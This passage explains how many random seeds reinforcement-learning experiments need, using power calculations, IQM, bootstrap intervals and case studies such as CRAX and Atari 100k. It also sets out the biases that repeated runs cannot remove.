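*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) used 100 seeds per task. Its "random search" is a simpler relative of evolution strategies, not a method for tuning hyperparameters. The policies were linear functions, so training was fast enough to repeat many times. On a computer with 48 CPUs, half of the 100 runs on a simulated humanoid reached the target score within 21 minutes.

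Mania and colleagues first tuned the method on the usual three seeds for each of six tasks and compared it with published results. They then ran the chosen configurations on 100 new seeds. The method learned a good policy about 70 per cent of the time on five of the tasks, but only about 20 per cent on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task.

The three-seed results had not shown this. In them, the method took an average of 24,000 episodes to reach the target on Walker2d, faster than two of the three rivals. If only a fifth of runs succeed, three new seeds would all succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But Mania and colleagues had used the original three seeds for tuning and picked the configuration that did best on them.

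The 100 runs also showed two kinds of failure. Some runs were slow and would have succeeded with more training. On the humanoid task, the slower runs produced odd ways of moving, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards. Other runs got stuck with a policy that small changes couldn't improve. An average over three runs would have hidden this difference, even though a larger budget per run can fix only the first kind of failure.

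### How many seeds are enough?

A standard formula gives the number of seeds needed to detect a difference of a given size:

seeds per arm = 2 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² × σ² / Δ².

An arm is one of the two algorithms, σ is the standard deviation across seeds, and Δ is the true difference the experimenter wants to detect. The value z_α/2 sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a rate of 5 per cent. The value z_β sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent.

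The formula comes from the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is √(2σ²/n) with n seeds per arm. The observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true difference Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Solving Δ = 2.80√(2σ²/n) for n gives the number of seeds needed per arm.

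*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies it to language models whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. The right-hand column shows the effect of doubling that standard deviation.

| True gain | Seeds per arm, σ = 0.05 | Seeds per arm, σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 63 |
| 3 points | 44 | 175 |
| 2 points | 99 | 393 |

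Detecting a 2-point gain therefore takes 198 runs in total. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed, and so does doubling the standard deviation. Reducing the noise can take less compute than adding seeds. In one of Verma's experiments, the scores of a model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which reduced the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7.

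Verma warns that only the standard deviation between independent runs belongs in the formula for the number of seeds. Researchers sometimes use the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set instead, which makes the result meaningless.

#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that σ is known, but in practice experimenters usually estimate it from a few pilot runs. With five pilot runs and normally distributed scores, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Where the table lists 16 seeds, the number needed could therefore be anywhere from 6 to about 130.

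The formula also assumes that both algorithms are equally noisy. If they aren't, σ_A² + σ_B² should replace 2σ². For small samples, the wider t-distribution should replace the normal distribution, which raises the required number of seeds from 16 to 17.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to one planned test. An experimenter who tests ten tasks separately has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the algorithms are equally good. Testing each task at 0.5 per cent keeps that chance to at most 5 per cent, but detecting a 5-point gain then takes 27 seeds per algorithm instead of 16.

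Adding seeds until the result becomes significant causes a similar problem. Testing after 5, 10, 15 and 20 seeds, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false positive rate from 5 to about 13 per cent. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing the number of seeds beforehand, or by adding seeds until the confidence interval reaches a width chosen in advance.

### Averages that describe no run

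A confidence interval for the average shrinks as the number of runs grows, so it can be narrow even when single runs differ enormously. Patterson and colleagues therefore treat an algorithm's performance as a distribution. For a simple algorithm in a maze, they plot all 30 runs behind the average and highlight the best and the worst. They also warn against discarding bad runs. Biologists sometimes exclude poorly performing animals after identifying genes that cause the problem, but reinforcement-learning experimenters rarely have such a justification.

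The DQN runs on Cartpole are an extreme case, with returns near either 20 or 250. The average is 89, but hardly any run scored close to that. For someone who trains one agent, the 30 per cent chance of success is more useful than the average.

A confidence interval from a few such runs can be badly wrong. There is a 17 per cent chance that all five runs in a set fail, and the interval is then a narrow band around 20. An experimenter would also need about 90 seeds per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent.

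A tolerance interval describes single runs, not their average. It contains at least a stated share of all possible runs, with a stated level of confidence. The simplest one stretches from the worst observed run to the best. With 46 runs, an experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that this range covers at least 90 per cent of all possible runs. The confidence falls to 82 per cent with 30 runs and to 8 per cent with five. An experimenter can estimate a rough average from five runs, but can learn very little from them about how badly the algorithm can fail.

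### Summaries over many tasks

Benchmarks such as Atari add another difficulty, because researchers must combine scores from dozens of games with only a few runs of each. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed tools for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They first put all games on one scale, usually with 0 for random play and 1 for a human player.

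Their main summary is the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs on all games. One game with an enormous score can largely determine the mean of all scores. The median over games has the opposite weakness, since nearly half the games could have scores of zero without affecting it.

A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above τ for each score τ, so it shows more than any single number. An algorithm whose profile is higher everywhere is better by any reasonable summary. If the profiles cross, the winner depends on which scores matter. This invented example has eight runs of each algorithm.

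| Invented example | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 9.0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Mean | 1.55 | 0.81 |
| IQM | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Runs above 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Runs above 1 | 13% | 25% |
| Runs above 2 | 13% | 0% |

Algorithm A has nearly twice the mean because of one run, while B has the higher IQM. The profiles cross between 1 and 2.

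Agarwal and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, they randomly draw as many runs as the original experiment had, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the IQM of the resampled runs across all games and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting IQMs form the confidence interval.

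The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of scores. For a single task with three runs, the 95 per cent interval for the mean extends from the worst run to the best. If the scores are symmetrically distributed, that interval misses the true mean a quarter of the time. Pooling 26 games with three runs each gives 78 scores, which makes the interval much more reliable.

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to Atari 100k, the benchmark of 26 games and 100,000 steps used to compare SimPLe and Rainbow. They trained several published algorithms 100 times on each game and found substantial discrepancies between conclusions from single averages and those from a fuller analysis. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the result more strongly, stating that several widely cited improvements vanish or reverse. Some such failures are inevitable when papers compare averages without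 intervals, because a change that has no effect will look like an improvement half the time, however many runs there are.

The IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, so an algorithm that fails completely in a fifth of its runs can have the same IQM as one that never fails. When failure is expensive, as it is with robots, the lower end of the performance profile matters more than the IQM.

### Three seeds against twenty

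Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how confidence intervals narrow with more seeds. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning, where a limit on cost applies. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. They expressed half the width of each 95 per cent interval as a percentage of the average score.

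The interval was about plus or minus 90 per cent with two seeds, 40 per cent with three, and 22 per cent with five. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, though they use ten for their main results. Whether five are enough depends on how large a difference researchers need to detect. With an interval of plus or minus 22 per cent, they can tell that one method scores half as much as another, but not that it scores 10 per cent less.

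On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them. An experimenter who ran only three seeds could not have detected this from the results.

Rare failures would explain this pattern. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73 per cent of the time and give a narrow interval around too high a score. Twenty runs will include at least one failure 88 per cent of the time, which widens the interval. Tomilin and colleagues report that agents occasionally failed to learn a useful policy on the hardest tasks, where the intervals stayed at about 30 per cent (with 20 seeds according to the main text, but ten according to the appendix). On the easiest tasks, ten seeds reduced the interval to about 5 per cent.

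### The cost of enough runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that rigorous benchmarks will often require too much computation to be practical, and that this is one reason poor practice persists despite many calls for improvement.

Finding out which games an algorithm is better on takes many more runs than finding out whether it is better on average. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 2-point difference between two algorithms on each of 26 games, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The sample-size formula gives 99 seeds per algorithm on each game, or 5,148 runs. At six GPU-hours per run, the average in the JumpStart study, these would occupy one GPU for three and a half years, excluding tuning. To detect the same difference in the average over all 26 games, four seeds per algorithm on each game are enough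 if the games are equally noisy, or 208 runs.

Jordan and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with smaller experiments that investigate how an algorithm works. Patterson and colleagues likewise want scientific studies to explain an algorithm's properties instead of showing that it is good. For example, a small maze is enough to test whether a new exploration rule visits more states. Such experiments are a sensible use of a small budget, but they don't help an engineer choose between PPO and SAC for a particular robot.

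Other researchers have tried to reduce the compute that benchmarks need, for example by using fewer tasks. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) identified five games whose scores predict an algorithm's median score on 57 games to within about 10 per cent. Using only these games eliminates over 90 per cent of the runs, and the saved compute could be used for more seeds. But more seeds can't remove the 10 per cent prediction error, so the five games can't determine which of two algorithms is better when their scores are close.

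Faster simulators shorten every run. CRAX runs entirely on a graphics processor, and PPO trained at 621,000 steps per second on one of its tasks. At that speed, the 1,280 runs would take about 12 days on one GPU. Safety-Gymnasium, the older benchmark it builds on, reached at most 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware, and at that speed the runs would take about a year. SAC ran at a third of PPO's speed in CRAX because it spends more time on updates, so each extra seed takes three times as long with SAC. A faster simulator saves little time when most of a run is spent generating text with a language model.

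Researchers can also share their runs. Open RL Benchmark, which Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a public collection of more than 25,000 recorded runs, totaling over eight years of computing, with full learning curves, hyperparameters and software versions. If a well-known algorithm already has hundreds of recorded runs, its average is almost free of noise, and the new algorithm needs only half as many seeds as usual. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 8 new runs of the new algorithm instead of 16 runs of each algorithm, or 32 in total. This saving is valid only if the new runs use the same environment version, run budget and scoring as the recorded ones.

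### What repetition cannot detect

If a comparison is biased, more runs only make the wrong answer look more precise.

Unequal tuning is one such bias, and running more seeds does not remove it. In CRAX's main results, which use ten seeds, FOCOPS beat three PPO-based algorithms on Point Push. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered the clip range, a PPO setting, from 0.3 to 0.1. The three algorithms' rewards rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS.

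Repeated runs also repeat any bug or undocumented choice in the code. Henderson and colleagues trained the cheetah with three published implementations of TRPO, using the same network and five seeds for each. The average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. Most of that spread comes from differences between the implementations. Someone who compared a new algorithm only with the third implementation could report a large, statistically significant improvement over TRPO, even if the algorithm did no better than the first.

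The score itself can be misleading. Mania and colleagues point out that the standard humanoid task gives 5 points for every step without a fall, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. An earlier study set its success threshold at 5,280. Passing such a threshold is little evidence that the humanoid can walk, no matter how many runs do so.

Finally, the tasks may not represent the problems that people care about. Henderson and colleagues also compared four algorithms on four simulated bodies.

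| Average return | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

The algorithms' order on HalfCheetah is exactly reversed on the other three tasks. The 95 per cent intervals for DDPG and TRPO are far apart on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, so more seeds would probably confirm both orders. A paper would recommend DDPG if it tested only HalfCheetah and TRPO if it tested only the other tasks. The stratified bootstrap doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because it redraws the runs but always keeps the same tasks.
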